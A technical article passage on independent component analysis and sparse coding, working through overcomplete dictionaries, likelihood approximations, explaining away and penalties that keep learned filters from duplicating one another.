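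The sources in the rectangle simulations by Calhoun and colleagues were always independent, so those simulations can't explain why infomax succeeds with non-overlapping rectangles. In the original simulation, infomax failed with a rectangle in one position and succeeded after it was moved, although the move didn't change the density of each map. A mismatch between the prior and the densities of the individual maps therefore can't alone explain the difference.

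The brain scan results are inconclusive because including more inactive voxels makes each map sparser and also brings its probability density closer to the prior. Calhoun and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment.

Neither title is quite right for infomax with a fixed sparse prior, which minimises the sum of the dependence between components and their mismatch with the prior. Daubechies and colleagues came close to this account when they suggested that an implicit L1 penalty might explain the success of both algorithms. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation*, a 2026 survey, still describes ICA in the usual way, as maximising statistical independence.

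### Sparse components that depend on one another

Some forms of dependence matter more than others. For example, two sources might each be exactly zero half the time and otherwise Gaussian, scaled to unit variance. Each then has an excess kurtosis of 3, the same as a Laplace source, whether the two are active independently, never together or always together.

| When the sources are active | Mutual information, true axes | Mutual information, 45° | Mean L1 norm, true axes | Mean L1 norm, 45° |
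|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | infinite | 1.13 | 1.36 |
| Never together | 1 bit | infinite | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Always together | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.13 | 1.13 |

Sources that are never active together are dependent, but both criteria are still optimal at the true axes. The L1 penalty separates those axes from other rotations by a wider margin than it does for independent sources, which may be why non-overlapping rectangles were easier to separate than independent ones. When the sources are always active together, every rotation gives the same values, so neither criterion identifies the true axes.

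Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, describe joint activity with a shared scale. Let sᵢ = σzᵢ, where the zᵢ are independent with zero mean and unit variance, and the positive random variable σ is common to several sources and independent of the zᵢ. The sources are uncorrelated, but their squares have covariance

E[σ⁴] − E[σ²]² = var(σ²)

so their magnitudes rise and fall together. If the zᵢ are Gaussian, each source is super-Gaussian whenever σ varies, yet the joint density depends only on the length of s and has no preferred axes. The always-together row of the table is an example, with σ equal to 0 or √2.

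The outcome is different if the zᵢ are themselves sparse. Rotating the sources also rotates the zᵢ and leaves σ as a common factor, so the expected L1 norm is E[σ] times its value for the zᵢ alone. Its minimum is therefore at the same rotation as for independent sources. With Laplace zᵢ, an L1 method finds the correct atoms even though the sources are dependent. The same would hold for language model features that shared a scale in this way. The likelihood is still wrong, because it multiplies the separate densities as though the sources were independent.

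Natural images fall between these two cases. Hyvärinen and colleagues found that the magnitudes of edge features remain correlated after ICA. In a sample of 100 pairs of components, the average mutual information was only about 30% lower with ICA than with PCA. They developed a version of ICA that arranges the components on a grid and lets neighbours share their variance. Trained on 50,000 image patches, it learned edge features much like those of ordinary ICA. The correlation between squared outputs fell with distance on the grid but levelled off above zero.

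The shared scale helps explain why Eichhorn and colleagues' spherically symmetric model fitted image patches better than ICA did. But ICA's edge filters still had a higher likelihood than a random rotation, so images aren't exactly spherically symmetric. Bénichou and Saito suggest that sparsity and independence led to similar features because edge filters turn small patches into something close to single spikes. They expected that patches of 64 × 64 pixels or more, which contain more varied scenes, would make both sets of features look very different from edge filters, but they didn't test this.

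## What happens to the likelihood when sources outnumber dimensions?

An overcomplete dictionary A has no inverse, so infinitely many source vectors s reproduce each data vector x exactly, and the likelihood becomes an integral over all of them. Estimating the dictionary and inferring the sources also become separate problems, because A and x no longer determine s.

### Adding up the exact solutions

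Take three atoms of unit length in the plane, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.5, 0.866), a₃ = (−0.5, 0.866)

Let the data vector be x = a₂. Because a₁ + a₃ = a₂, the source vectors that reproduce x exactly are

s = (t, 1 − t, t)

for any number t. There is one free number because there is one more atom than dimensions. With m atoms in n dimensions there are m − n.

Without noise, the likelihood of a data vector is

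p(x|A) = (1/√det(AAᵀ)) ∫ p₁(s₁)p₂(s₂)…pₘ(sₘ) dℓ

where the integral runs over the set of exact solutions and dℓ measures length, area or volume within that set. If A is square, the set shrinks to the single point Wx and √det(AAᵀ) equals |det A|, which gives the ICA likelihood again.

In the example, AAᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the factor in front is 1/1.5. Increasing t by 1 covers a length of √3. Under the unit-scale Laplace prior, p(s) = ½exp(−|s|), the likelihood is

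p(x|A) = (√3/1.5) · ⅛ · ∫ exp(−2|t| − |1 − t|) dt = 0.058

This integral is easy because it has one dimension. With 128 atoms and 64-pixel patches, the integral has 64 dimensions, and no simple formula for it is available when the prior is sparse.

Observing x also makes the sources dependent. They are independent under the prior, but once x is known, s₁ + s₂ = 1 and s₁ = s₃, so any one of them determines the other two.

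Whitening no longer reduces the search to a rotation either. As *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) explains, a matrix with more columns than rows can't have full column rank, so no linear transformation makes its columns orthogonal. That paper's method estimates only the mixing matrix and leaves the sources to other techniques, such as those of dictionary learning. In the three-atom example, sources of equal variance give data that are already white up to an overall scale, but the covariance gives only three equations for the six entries of A. That leaves three free parameters, whereas a 2 × 2 dictionary would have only one, the rotation angle. The dictionary may still be unique up to order and scale, and *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) studies which mixing matrices have this property.

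### Choosing one code

Four of the exact solutions are worth comparing.

| Code for x = a₂ | Sources | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 norm | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Least squares | (1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 1.33 |
| Posterior mean, unit-scale Laplace prior | (0.29, 0.71, 0.29) | 1.29 |
| Atoms 1 and 3 only | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |

The least-squares code has the smallest sum of squared coefficients and is the most probable code under a Gaussian prior with equal variances. It is a linear function of x, but it spreads activity over all the atoms. In *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski fitted a 64-sample segment of speech with 128 Fourier functions. They needed far more coefficients of significant size with a Gaussian prior than with a Laplace prior.

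The L1 code is the MAP estimate under the Laplace prior when there is no noise. It generally needs at most n nonzero coefficients, so finding it amounts to choosing atoms that form a complete dictionary and inverting that dictionary. The choice of atoms depends on the data. A vector between 0 and 60 degrees uses atoms 1 and 2, and a vector between 60 and 120 degrees uses atoms 2 and 3. The code is linear within each sector, but no single filter matrix produces it everywhere. Olshausen and Field suggested that such departures from linearity might explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists observe in cortical cells.

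### Explaining away

The inner products of x with the three atoms are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so each atom looks relevant when considered alone. The L1 code still sets the first and third coefficients to zero, because atom 2 already accounts for the part of x that those atoms match. This competition between atoms is called explaining away.

Sparse coding with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 shows the mechanism. The optimal code is (0, 0.9, 0). To decide whether atom i should be active, one subtracts the contributions of the other atoms from its inner product with the data:

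aᵢ·x − Σ_{j≠i} (aᵢ·aⱼ)sⱼ

For atom 1 this is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so its coefficient stays at zero. If atom 2 were missing from the dictionary, atoms 1 and 3 would each get a coefficient of 0.8 for the same data vector. A coefficient therefore depends on which other atoms are in the dictionary, whereas the response of a given ICA filter doesn't depend on the other filters.

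*Representation Learning* (2012) calls sparse coding an excellent example of explaining away, since it can select the most appropriate atoms and set the rest to zero, even when the rest correlate strongly with the input. This requires solving an optimisation problem for every data point. Explaining away matters more as dictionaries grow. *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* reports models with 2,000 atoms for data reduced to 200 dimensions, where the atoms should interact more strongly during inference.

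### Is the sparsest code the right one?

If the true sources were (1, 0, 1), the L1 code, (0, 1, 0), would be wrong about all three. This is plausible under the Laplace prior, whose density at (1, 0, 1) is 37% of its density at (0, 1, 0). Integrating over t gives a probability of about one third that s₁ and s₃ are both larger than s₂.

For the same dictionary, if the true sources are (s₁, s₂, s₃), the exact solutions are (s₁ + t, s₂ − t, s₃ + t) for any real t. Minimising the L1 norm sets t to the median of −s₁, s₂ and −s₃, which always makes one coefficient zero. Laplace sources are all nonzero with probability 1, so with probability 1 the L1 code fails to recover them exactly.

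For unit-scale Laplace sources, which have a variance of 2, the mean squared error per source is 0.67 with least squares, 0.64 with the L1 code and 0.58 with the posterior mean. The L1 code is only slightly more accurate than the linear least-squares estimate. Since no estimator has a lower mean squared error than the posterior mean, at least 29% of each source's variance remains unexplained even when A is known exactly.

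Sources that are often exactly zero behave very differently. Suppose each source is active with probability 0.1 and has a standard Gaussian value when active. Without noise, the L1 code recovers all three sources exactly in 95% of cases where at least one is active. It always succeeds when only one source is active, and succeeds half the time when two are.

The posterior changes just as much. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the model, summing over the eight combinations of active and inactive sources for x = a₂ gives a posterior probability of 96.7% to atom 2 alone and 0.8% to atoms 1 and 3 together without atom 2. The posterior mean is (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), close to the L1 code. So the (1, 0, 1) explanation is a serious alternative under the Laplace prior but unlikely under a prior with exact zeros. Lewicki and Olshausen similarly argued that, for overcomplete image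 codes, a Laplace prior isn't sparse enough to reflect that some coefficients will be zero.

### Why MAP learning departs from maximum likelihood

In the complete case without noise, the MAP estimate of the sources is exact, and the MAP shortcut omits only the volume term. In the overcomplete case, the estimate is also inexact, even without noise. For example, when x = a₂ and there is no noise, the posterior standard deviation of t is 0.59.

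MAP codes are also smaller on average than the true sources. In the three-atom dictionary, the L1 norm of the MAP code equals the difference between the largest and smallest of −s₁, s₂ and −s₃. For unit-scale Laplace sources, this difference averages 2.25, while the L1 norm of the true sources averages 3. The estimated coefficients therefore have a mean absolute value of 0.75 instead of 1.

Fang, Mudigonda and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics*, trace the growth of atoms under MAP learning to this bias. The dictionary update shows how the growth happens. For a unit-length atom and the unit-scale Laplace prior, the rate at which each data vector changes the atom's length is

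MAP learning: |ŝᵢ|

Maximum likelihood: E[|sᵢ| given x] − 1

The MAP rate is never negative, so no data vector shortens an atom. Under maximum likelihood, some data vectors lengthen the atom and others shorten it, and at the true dictionary these changes average to zero because E|sᵢ| = 1.

For x = a₂, MAP learning lengthens atom 2 at a rate of 1 and leaves the other two atoms unchanged. Maximum likelihood shortens atom 2 at a rate of 0.22 and atoms 1 and 3 at a rate of 0.50. Atoms 1 and 3 change under maximum likelihood because they might have been active, even though their MAP coefficients are zero.

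Rescaling the atoms after each update stops their growth, but it doesn't give atoms 1 and 3 the update they would have received from the full likelihood.

### The Gaussian approximation

Lewicki and Sejnowski wanted an objective that keeps the volume of the posterior. They objected that Olshausen and Field's approximation tends to break down when the noise is low or the dictionary is highly overcomplete.

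They expanded the logarithm of the integrand to second order around the MAP estimate ŝ, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one. Its width depends on the same matrix H = AᵀA/σ² + B as for a square dictionary. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the negative log posterior. The result is

log p(x|A) ≈ constant − ‖x − Aŝ‖²/(2σ²) + log p(ŝ) − ½ log det H

The first three terms are the MAP objective. The last term measures the width of the peak and, unlike log|det W|, is defined for a dictionary of any shape.

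An overcomplete dictionary creates a difficulty with H. The m × m matrix AᵀA has rank at most n. In the three-atom example, its eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is (1, −1, 1), the direction along which the exact solutions lie. All the curvature in that direction has to come from the prior. The Laplace prior provides none, because its −log p(s) is two straight lines that meet in a corner at zero. Lewicki and Sejnowski therefore round off the corner by replacing the slope of the log prior with −θ tanh(βs), where θ is the size of the exact slope away from zero and a larger β gives a sharper corner.

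The Gaussian's width then depends on β. For x = a₂ with θ = 1, its standard deviation along t is about 0.26 at β = 10 and 0.08 at β = 100, compared with 0.59 for the exact posterior. Increasing β makes the prior more faithful but the approximation worse, because the Gaussian is fitted to the tip of the corner and not to the long tails. A single maximum doesn't guarantee that the Gaussian has the right width, although Lewicki and Olshausen considered the approximation reasonable because the posterior usually has only one.

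### From the approximation to the ICA rule

This objective leads to Lewicki and Olshausen's corrected rule, which adds the term −AH⁻¹ to Olshausen and Field's MAP rule. They drop the terms that describe how B changes with ŝ. After multiplication by AAᵀ, and with η again the score of the prior, the rule for a dictionary of any shape is

ΔA ∝ −A(η(ŝ)ŝᵀ + AᵀAH⁻¹/σ²)

When the dictionary is square and the noise goes to zero, AᵀAH⁻¹/σ² becomes the identity matrix and ŝ becomes Wx. A small change in A changes its inverse, W, by ΔW = −W ΔA W, so the result is the natural-gradient rule of infomax.

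For an overcomplete dictionary, AᵀAH⁻¹/σ² can't be the identity, because its rank is at most n. Lewicki and Sejnowski replace it with the identity anyway, which removes every matrix inverse from the rule. Lewicki and Olshausen report that this works well in many cases but can break down, and they give a more careful approximation based on the eigenvectors of AᵀA.

The table compares the rules on the single data vector x = a₂, for very low noise and large β. It shows the rate of change in each atom's length, with the factor AAᵀ = 1.5I divided out.

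| Learning rule | Atoms 1 and 3 | Atom 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0 | +1.00 |
| Gaussian approximation with the identity shortcut | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| Gaussian approximation | −0.50 | 0 |
| Exact likelihood | −0.50 | −0.22 |

The Gaussian rule estimates the width poorly, but it agrees with the exact likelihood on atoms 1 and 3 and is much closer to it than the MAP rule is on atom 2. We can't tell from one data vector how the errors average out over a whole data set.

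Lewicki and Sejnowski tested their simplified rule on data from three and from four sources mixed into two channels, using both exponential and Laplace sources. The directions of the learned atoms matched the true ones in every case, typically after fewer than 20 updates on batches of 200 data points. The lengths were less accurate, and they suspected that the approximation to the likelihood was the cause. They also warned that mixing many sources into two channels loses information, which limits how well the sources can be separated. An algorithm can therefore find the directions of A accurately while the sources stay uncertain.

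### Sampling from the posterior

The exact gradient of the likelihood is an average over the posterior, so another option is to estimate it by averaging over samples of s drawn from the posterior. The main difficulty is speed, because a sparse prior makes the posterior sharply peaked, which slows ordinary sampling methods.

In *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior*, Olshausen and Millman choose a prior that allows most of the integration to be done analytically. Each coefficient has a hidden switch. When the switch is off, the coefficient follows a narrow Gaussian around zero, and when it is on, a wide one. For any fixed setting of the switches, the posterior is Gaussian and the integral over the coefficients has a closed form, as in the eight-case calculation above, so only the switches need to be sampled.

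With 128 coefficients, the switches have 2¹²⁸ possible settings, but most have negligible probability. Olshausen and Millman use Gibbs sampling, which goes through the switches in turn and flips each one at random, with the posterior probability of the flip. For each image patch, they averaged over 40 sweeps after 10 initial sweeps.

The model was trained on 8 × 8 patches of whitened natural images, starting from a nearly Gaussian prior. The prior became sparse during learning, and the atoms resembled those of other methods. The prior also became sparse in a version with three Gaussians that started spread apart and could have stayed that way. When the prior was forced to have two separate peaks, the atoms didn't become localised and oriented.

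Fang and colleagues sample the coefficients directly with Langevin dynamics. The coefficients move downhill on the sparse-coding objective, as in MAP inference, but with random noise added at every step. Over time, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For x = a₂ and low noise, they would fluctuate along the line (t, 1 − t, t) around an average of t = 0.29 instead of settling at t = 0. The dictionary changes at the same time but much more slowly, so its changes depend on the average of many samples, and the atoms then need no normalisation.

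Sampling also makes it possible to learn the noise level and the strength of the prior. Minimising the sparse-coding objective over those quantities wouldn't work, because setting the penalty's weight to zero removes the penalty. The likelihood gives a sensible condition for each, such as that σ² should equal the average squared residual per dimension under the posterior. Fang and colleagues used this to learn the sparsity of natural images and, on synthetic data, the size of the dictionary. Their method also handles priors under which coefficients can be exactly zero, by thresholding a continuous variable that follows the Langevin dynamics.

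### Variational learning

Variational methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q(s) and maximise a lower bound on the likelihood:

log p(x|A) ≥ E_q[log p(x, s|A)] + H(q)

Here H(q) is the entropy of q, and the gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the true posterior. The entropy term increases as q widens, so it serves the same purpose as the volume term. MAP learning keeps only the first term and evaluates it at a single point.

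Olshausen and Millman contrast their sampler with the approach of Attias, who also used a mixture-of-Gaussians prior but either summed over all settings of the switches or approximated the posterior variationally. According to Fang and colleagues, Berkes and others also used a variational approximation to learn the size of a dictionary.

The quality of the bound depends on the family that q comes from. A common choice makes the sources independent under q, which can make q much too narrow. In the three-atom example, the true posterior lies along a line on which s₁ and s₂ sum to 1. Independent values of s₁, s₂ and s₃ can reproduce x to within the noise only if each varies by no more than about σ. With σ = 0.1, the best independent q has a standard deviation of about 0.1 for each source, while the true value is close to 0.59. As the noise vanishes, q shrinks to a point and comes to resemble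 the MAP estimate. A q with correlated sources avoids this but has more parameters to fit.

Some researchers avoid inference altogether by keeping one linear filter per source, but this changes the model instead of approximating its likelihood.

### Do more atoms encode images more cheaply?

A better model of the data gives a shorter code, because the ideal code for x takes −log₂ p(x) bits at a given precision. Lewicki and Olshausen used this to test whether an overcomplete dictionary models natural images better. They trained dictionaries of 64 and 128 atoms on 8 × 8 patches of whitened images and estimated how many bits were needed to encode new patches to a precision of about 7.8 bits per pixel.

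They estimated the code length in two ways. The first calculates it from the likelihood, using the Gaussian approximation. The second finds the MAP coefficients, rounds them and measures their entropy, but ignores the bits needed to encode any misfit between the patch and its reconstruction. The code lengths below are in bits per pixel.

| Dictionary | Atoms | Cost from the likelihood | Cost from the entropy |
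|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 64 | 4.69 | 4.11 |
| ICA | 64 | 4.80 | 4.71 |
| PCA | 64 | 5.43 | 5.22 |
| Fourier | 64 | 5.48 | 5.34 |
| Learned | 128 | 6.28 | 6.81 |
| Gabor functions fitted to the learned atoms | 128 | 6.46 | 6.33 |
| Fourier | 128 | 7.35 | 7.89 |

Among the complete dictionaries, the learned one did slightly better than ICA. The methods differ here only in that ICA assumed no noise and a prior density proportional to 1/cosh(s), which is less sparse than the Laplace density.

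Doubling the number of atoms made the code longer by 1.6 bits per pixel on the likelihood estimate and by 2.7 on the entropy estimate. The entropy of each coefficient fell from 4.1 to 3.4 bits, but there were twice as many coefficients to encode.

On 12 × 12 patches, the algorithm learned 144 atoms in the complete case and 288 in the overcomplete one. Learning the larger dictionary was at least partly successful, because its atoms covered positions, orientations and spatial frequencies more densely. The number of atoms grew from 23 to 78 in the middle frequency band and from 117 to 206 in the high band, but stayed at 4 in the low band.

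Lewicki and Olshausen offer two explanations for the higher cost: the approximation to the likelihood may be inaccurate, and the assumption of independent coefficients becomes less accurate as atoms are added. The first is worth taking seriously because adding an atom of length zero leaves the exact likelihood p(x|A) unchanged, since the prior on its coefficient integrates to 1. The best dictionary of 128 atoms therefore can't have a lower exact likelihood on the training data than the best one of 64.

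The Gaussian approximation lacks this property because, for an unused atom, it replaces the integral of the smoothed prior, which is 1, with the area of a Gaussian fitted to the prior's peak. With θ = 1, that area is 0.37 at β = 10 and 0.12 at β = 100, so each unused atom adds 1.4 or 3.0 bits to the estimated code length. For a patch of 64 pixels, 64 unused atoms would add 1.4 bits per pixel at β = 10. This is about the size of the increase that Lewicki and Olshausen measured, although the exact amount depends on their values of θ and β.

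The entropy estimate is biased in the same direction. It counts the bits needed to specify one code, such as (0, 1, 0), even when many other codes would reproduce the patch equally well, whereas the likelihood sums the probability of all of them. Lewicki and Olshausen compared their two estimates on artificial images made of independent Laplace pixels and got 4.89 and 4.87 bits, but the dictionary in that test was complete.

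Olshausen and Millman compared dictionaries of 48, 64, 96 and 128 atoms and found that the overcomplete ones needed fewer bits to encode patches at high precision. The advantage appeared only well beyond about 14 decibels, the precision at which errors stop being visible. They thought overcomplete dictionaries might also need fewer bits at lower precision if the model included the dependencies between coefficients.

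In *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki build a dictionary by repeating a few learned patterns at every position and scale. At a fixed number of bits, a version with a third more coefficients than pixels reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 11.9 decibels, compared with 11.2 for the complete learned version and 11.2 and 11.4 for two standard wavelet dictionaries. All the reconstructions looked identical to the original. At stronger compression the learned dictionaries lost their advantage, probably because rounding errors do more damage when atoms aren't orthogonal.

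For 64-sample segments of speech, Lewicki and Sejnowski measured 2.19 bits per sample with a learned dictionary of 128 atoms and 3.86 with a Fourier dictionary. Both dictionaries were the same size, so the comparison shows the benefit of learning the atoms but not of having more of them. In a later paper, *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (2000), Lewicki and Sejnowski argue that overcomplete dictionaries can approximate the distribution of the data better and so encode it more efficiently. Lewicki and Olshausen accept that this happens on some data sets but didn't find it on natural images.

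## Can ICA with more filters than dimensions replace sparse coding?

One way to make ICA overcomplete is to keep the linear outputs u = Wx and give W more rows than the data have dimensions. This avoids the optimisation that sparse coding needs for each data point. In simulations, this method can find the atoms of a dictionary with twice as many atoms as dimensions, provided the codes aren't too sparse. Sparse coding finds the atoms over a wider range of conditions and, unlike this form of ICA, can also recover the sources.

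### A density built from filter outputs

An energy-based model defines the density of the data directly from the outputs:

p(x) = (1/Z) exp(−Σᵢ g(wᵢ·x))

The sum is the energy of x, and data vectors with low energy are probable. The normalising constant Z is the integral of the exponential over all x, so it depends on W.

If W is square and exp(−g) integrates to 1, changing variables from x to u gives Z = 1/|det W|. Then log p(x) is the ICA log-likelihood, with −g as the log density of each source and −log Z as the log-determinant term. Osindero (2004) derives this equivalence in *Contrastive Topographic Models*.

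*Topographic Product Models Applied To Natural Scene Statistics* (Osindero, Welling and Hinton, 2005) uses the energy Σᵢ αᵢ log(1 + ½(wᵢ·x)²). The model is a product of experts, which multiplies simple densities together, here one Student-t density per filter. Compared with a quadratic penalty, this energy penalises small outputs more and large ones less, which favours sparse outputs. With a square W, the model is ICA with Student-t priors.

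With more filters than dimensions, the outputs become dependent. Take three filters in the plane with the same directions as the three atoms of the previous section, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. For every data vector,

u₁ − u₂ + u₃ = 0

so any two outputs determine the third. In the overcomplete model of the previous section, by contrast, the three sources are independent until one observes x.

Osindero relates the two models through a square ICA model with three independent sources in three dimensions. Keeping only the cases in which an extra measurement, s₁ − s₂ + s₃, equals zero gives the energy-based model, which is a slice through the joint density of the sources. The generative model keeps all source vectors and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same x, which makes it a projection of that density.

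The function g therefore no longer gives the density of an output. If g(u) = |u|, each expert alone would be a Laplace density with a mean absolute value of 1. But for any filters that span n dimensions, the sum of the absolute outputs averages exactly n. In the three-filter example, the sum averages 2, so each output has a mean absolute value of 2/3.

With more filters than dimensions, the normalising constant Z also no longer prevents duplicate filters. With two filters in the plane, Z goes to infinity as they become parallel, just as the log-determinant goes to minus infinity. With three filters and g(u) = |u|, Z is 1.73 when the directions are evenly spaced and 2 when two filters coincide and the third is perpendicular to them. This increase in Z lowers the log-likelihood by 0.14 nats per data point, which a slightly better fit to the data can outweigh.

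Infomax and maximum likelihood part ways here too. Shriki and colleagues extended infomax to more outputs than inputs, and Osindero shows that the output entropy is then

H(y) = −KL + log(volume)

where KL is the divergence from the data distribution to an energy-based model defined by the network's slopes. The volume is that of the curved surface on which the outputs lie. In the square case the outputs fill a cube of volume 1, which leaves the earlier result, H(y) = −KL. In the overcomplete case, maximising entropy also rewards filters that enlarge the surface, whether or not they fit the data better.

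### Analysis and synthesis

Elad, Milanfar and Rubinstein (2007), in *Analysis versus synthesis in signal priors*, divide probability models of signals into two families. A synthesis prior describes a signal as a combination of atoms, while an analysis prior assigns the signal a probability based on measurements of it. Sparse coding is a synthesis method, and overcomplete ICA with linear outputs is an analysis method. Selesnick and Figueiredo (2009), in *Signal restoration with overcomplete wavelet transforms*, note that the two kinds of prior are equivalent for orthonormal transforms but different for overcomplete ones. The two priors are also equivalent for any invertible dictionary A with W = A⁻¹, because then the only code that reproduces x is Wx.

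The three directions in the plane show how much they can differ. The table gives the L1 penalty of two unit-length data vectors under each prior. For synthesis, the penalty is the smallest L1 norm of any code that reproduces the vector.

| Direction of the data vector | Analysis: Σ\|wᵢ·x\| | Synthesis: smallest Σ\|sᵢ\| |
|---|---|---|
| Along an atom (60°) | 2 | 1 |
| Midway between two atoms (90°) | 1.73 | 1.15 |

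The synthesis prior favours vectors along the atoms, whereas the analysis prior favours vectors midway between them, because a vector midway between two atoms is perpendicular to one filter and makes that filter's output zero.

ICA outputs also usually contain fewer zeros than a sparse code can. With 64 filters in 32 dimensions, a nonzero data vector can be perpendicular to at most 31 filters, unless the filters have special alignments, so at least 33 outputs are nonzero. A sparse code for the same vector might have only 12 nonzero coefficients, or even one.

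### Training without the normalising constant

Maximising the likelihood of an energy-based model means lowering the energy of the observed data and raising the energy of samples drawn from the model. Sampling avoids the need to compute Z, but it is slow. Osindero uses Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence, which starts the sampler at the data points and runs it for only a few steps, often just one. This makes learning much faster, but the updates only approximate the gradient of the objective, so convergence isn't guaranteed.

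Score matching avoids sampling altogether. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, fits the gradient of the model's log density with respect to x to the same gradient for the data. Z doesn't depend on x, so it drops out. The gradient for the data is unknown, but it enters the squared difference only through a product with the model's gradient, and integration by parts turns that product into an ordinary average over data points. For smooth g, the objective becomes

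minimise E[ ½‖Σᵢ g′(uᵢ)wᵢ‖² − Σᵢ g″(uᵢ)‖wᵢ‖² ]

Expanding the squared length gives a term g′(uᵢ)g′(uⱼ)(wᵢ·wⱼ) for each pair of filters. This term increases the loss when two similar filters respond to the same data, so score matching doesn't need a separate penalty against duplicate filters.

### Reconstruction ICA

Another approach gives up on a normalised density and adds a cost on W to the sparsity penalty. In complete ICA on whitened data, the constraint WWᵀ = I keeps the filters apart, but an overcomplete W can't meet it. Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, therefore replace it with a reconstruction error:

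minimise over W: E‖WᵀWx − x‖² + λ Σᵢ E[g(wᵢ·x)]

This is a linear autoencoder that encodes the data x as Wx and decodes Wx with the transpose of W. Its encoder applies no threshold, unlike those of the sparse autoencoders used on language models.

On whitened data, the reconstruction error doesn't depend on any other property of the data. Since E[xxᵀ] = I,

E‖(WᵀW − I)x‖² = ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where the norm on the right is the sum of squared matrix entries. Write out the squares for WᵀW, which is n × n, and for WWᵀ, which is m × m. The traces of WᵀW and WWᵀ are equal, and so are the traces of their squares, which gives

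‖WᵀW − Iₙ‖² = ‖WWᵀ − Iₘ‖² − (m − n)

The matrix WWᵀ is the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products of all pairs of filters. If every filter has unit length, its diagonal entries are 1 and the others are cosines, so the reconstruction error equals

Σ_{i≠j} cos²θᵢⱼ − (m − n)

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between filters i and j. A reconstruction cost on white data is therefore a penalty on squared cosines.

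For a square W, letting λ go to zero makes the filters orthonormal, and the sparsity term then determines the rotation, which is ICA on whitened data. Le and colleagues also say that their method equals sparse coding if one uses Wx as the coefficients and ignores the limits on the lengths of the atoms. Using Wx removes the inference step, and therefore explaining away, so the equivalence doesn't cover sparse coding as researchers normally use it.

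Reconstruction ICA's main practical advantage is speed. On 20,000 image patches of 16 × 16 pixels, with twice as many filters as pixels, it took 1,000 seconds and score matching took 33,000. With six times as many filters as pixels, the times were 3,700 and 180,000 seconds. Reconstruction ICA also learned structured filters from unwhitened images, where ordinary ICA learned noisy ones. On the STL-10 image classification benchmark, its features gave an accuracy of 52.9%. The previous best was 51.5%, and the difference is within the margin of error. Classification accuracy doesn't show whether the filters match the directions that generated the data.

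Le and colleagues also constrain the length of the filters. They point out that without this constraint, some filters can shrink to zero, because a complete subset of the filters is enough to reconstruct the data. Shrinking them can even lower the sparsity penalty. For example, two copies of an orthonormal basis, each scaled by 0.71, reconstruct the data perfectly, but their L1 penalty is 1.41 times that of one full-length copy with the other filters at zero.

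### Why squared cosines allow duplicates

In image networks where each filter covers only a small region, Le and colleagues found many copied filters when they enforced orthogonality only within each location. Applying the reconstruction cost across all locations prevented the copying. But Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2019), in *Learning Overcomplete, Low Coherence Dictionaries with Linear Inference*, prove that when m is a multiple of n and the filters have unit length, some of this cost's global minima consist of exact copies, so it can't be relied on to prevent duplicates.

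Livezey and colleagues call the sum of squared cosines between filters the L2 cost. It can be at its minimum even when some filters are identical. The n eigenvalues of WᵀW add up to m because each of the m filters has unit length. The L2 cost equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues minus m, so it is smallest when every eigenvalue equals m/n. Stacking m/n copies of an orthonormal basis meets this condition, although the repeated filters give a coherence of 1.

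They also show that rotating one of the copies doesn't change the cost, because the squared cosines between a unit vector and the members of an orthonormal basis add up to 1 however the basis is oriented. The table compares penalties for two orthonormal bases in the plane, summed over all i ≠ j. The last two columns show two of the replacements that Livezey and colleagues propose.

| Angle between the bases | Coherence | Squared cosines | Fourth powers of cosines | Coulomb penalty |
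|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 4 | 4 | infinite |
| 22.5° | 0.92 | 4 | 3 | 6.8 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |

When the penalty is flat, the solution depends on the sparsity term, which favours duplicates. This term is a sum over filters, with no added penalty for repeating one. If one orthonormal basis gives the sparsest outputs, a filter set made of two orthonormal bases therefore minimizes the term by using that basis twice. In sparse coding, a duplicate atom would have no effect on an L1 code, because the two copies would share a coefficient that one of them could carry alone.

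### Penalties that separate the filters

The L4 cost raises the cosines to the fourth power instead of squaring them, which gives large overlaps more weight. The Coulomb cost treats filters as electric charges that repel each other and adds 1/sin θᵢⱼ − 1 for each pair, so it becomes infinite for duplicate filters. The random prior, an older penalty by Hyvärinen and Inki, adds −log(1 − cos²θᵢⱼ), which also becomes infinite for duplicates.

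Livezey and colleagues first minimised these penalties without any data, for 64 filters in 32 dimensions. They started from two copies of an orthonormal basis with slight noise added. The L2 penalty left the near-duplicate filters in place, while the other penalties pushed them apart. When the filters started at random, the L4 penalty gave the lowest coherence.

The random prior and Coulomb costs did less well because they behave like squared cosines when two filters are nearly perpendicular, which pushes many pairs towards exactly 90 degrees. But the sum of squared cosines can't fall below m(m − n)/n, which is 64 here, so if some pairs are perpendicular, others must be closer together. The best conceivable result is for all 2,016 pairs to be 82.8 degrees apart, yet the L2 cost would be the same as for 32 exact duplicates. Livezey and colleagues therefore also tried "flattened" versions of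 the random prior and Coulomb costs, with the quadratic term removed. These reached a coherence about as low as the L4 cost did, although no penalty reached the theoretical limit.

### Can linear filters recover a dictionary?

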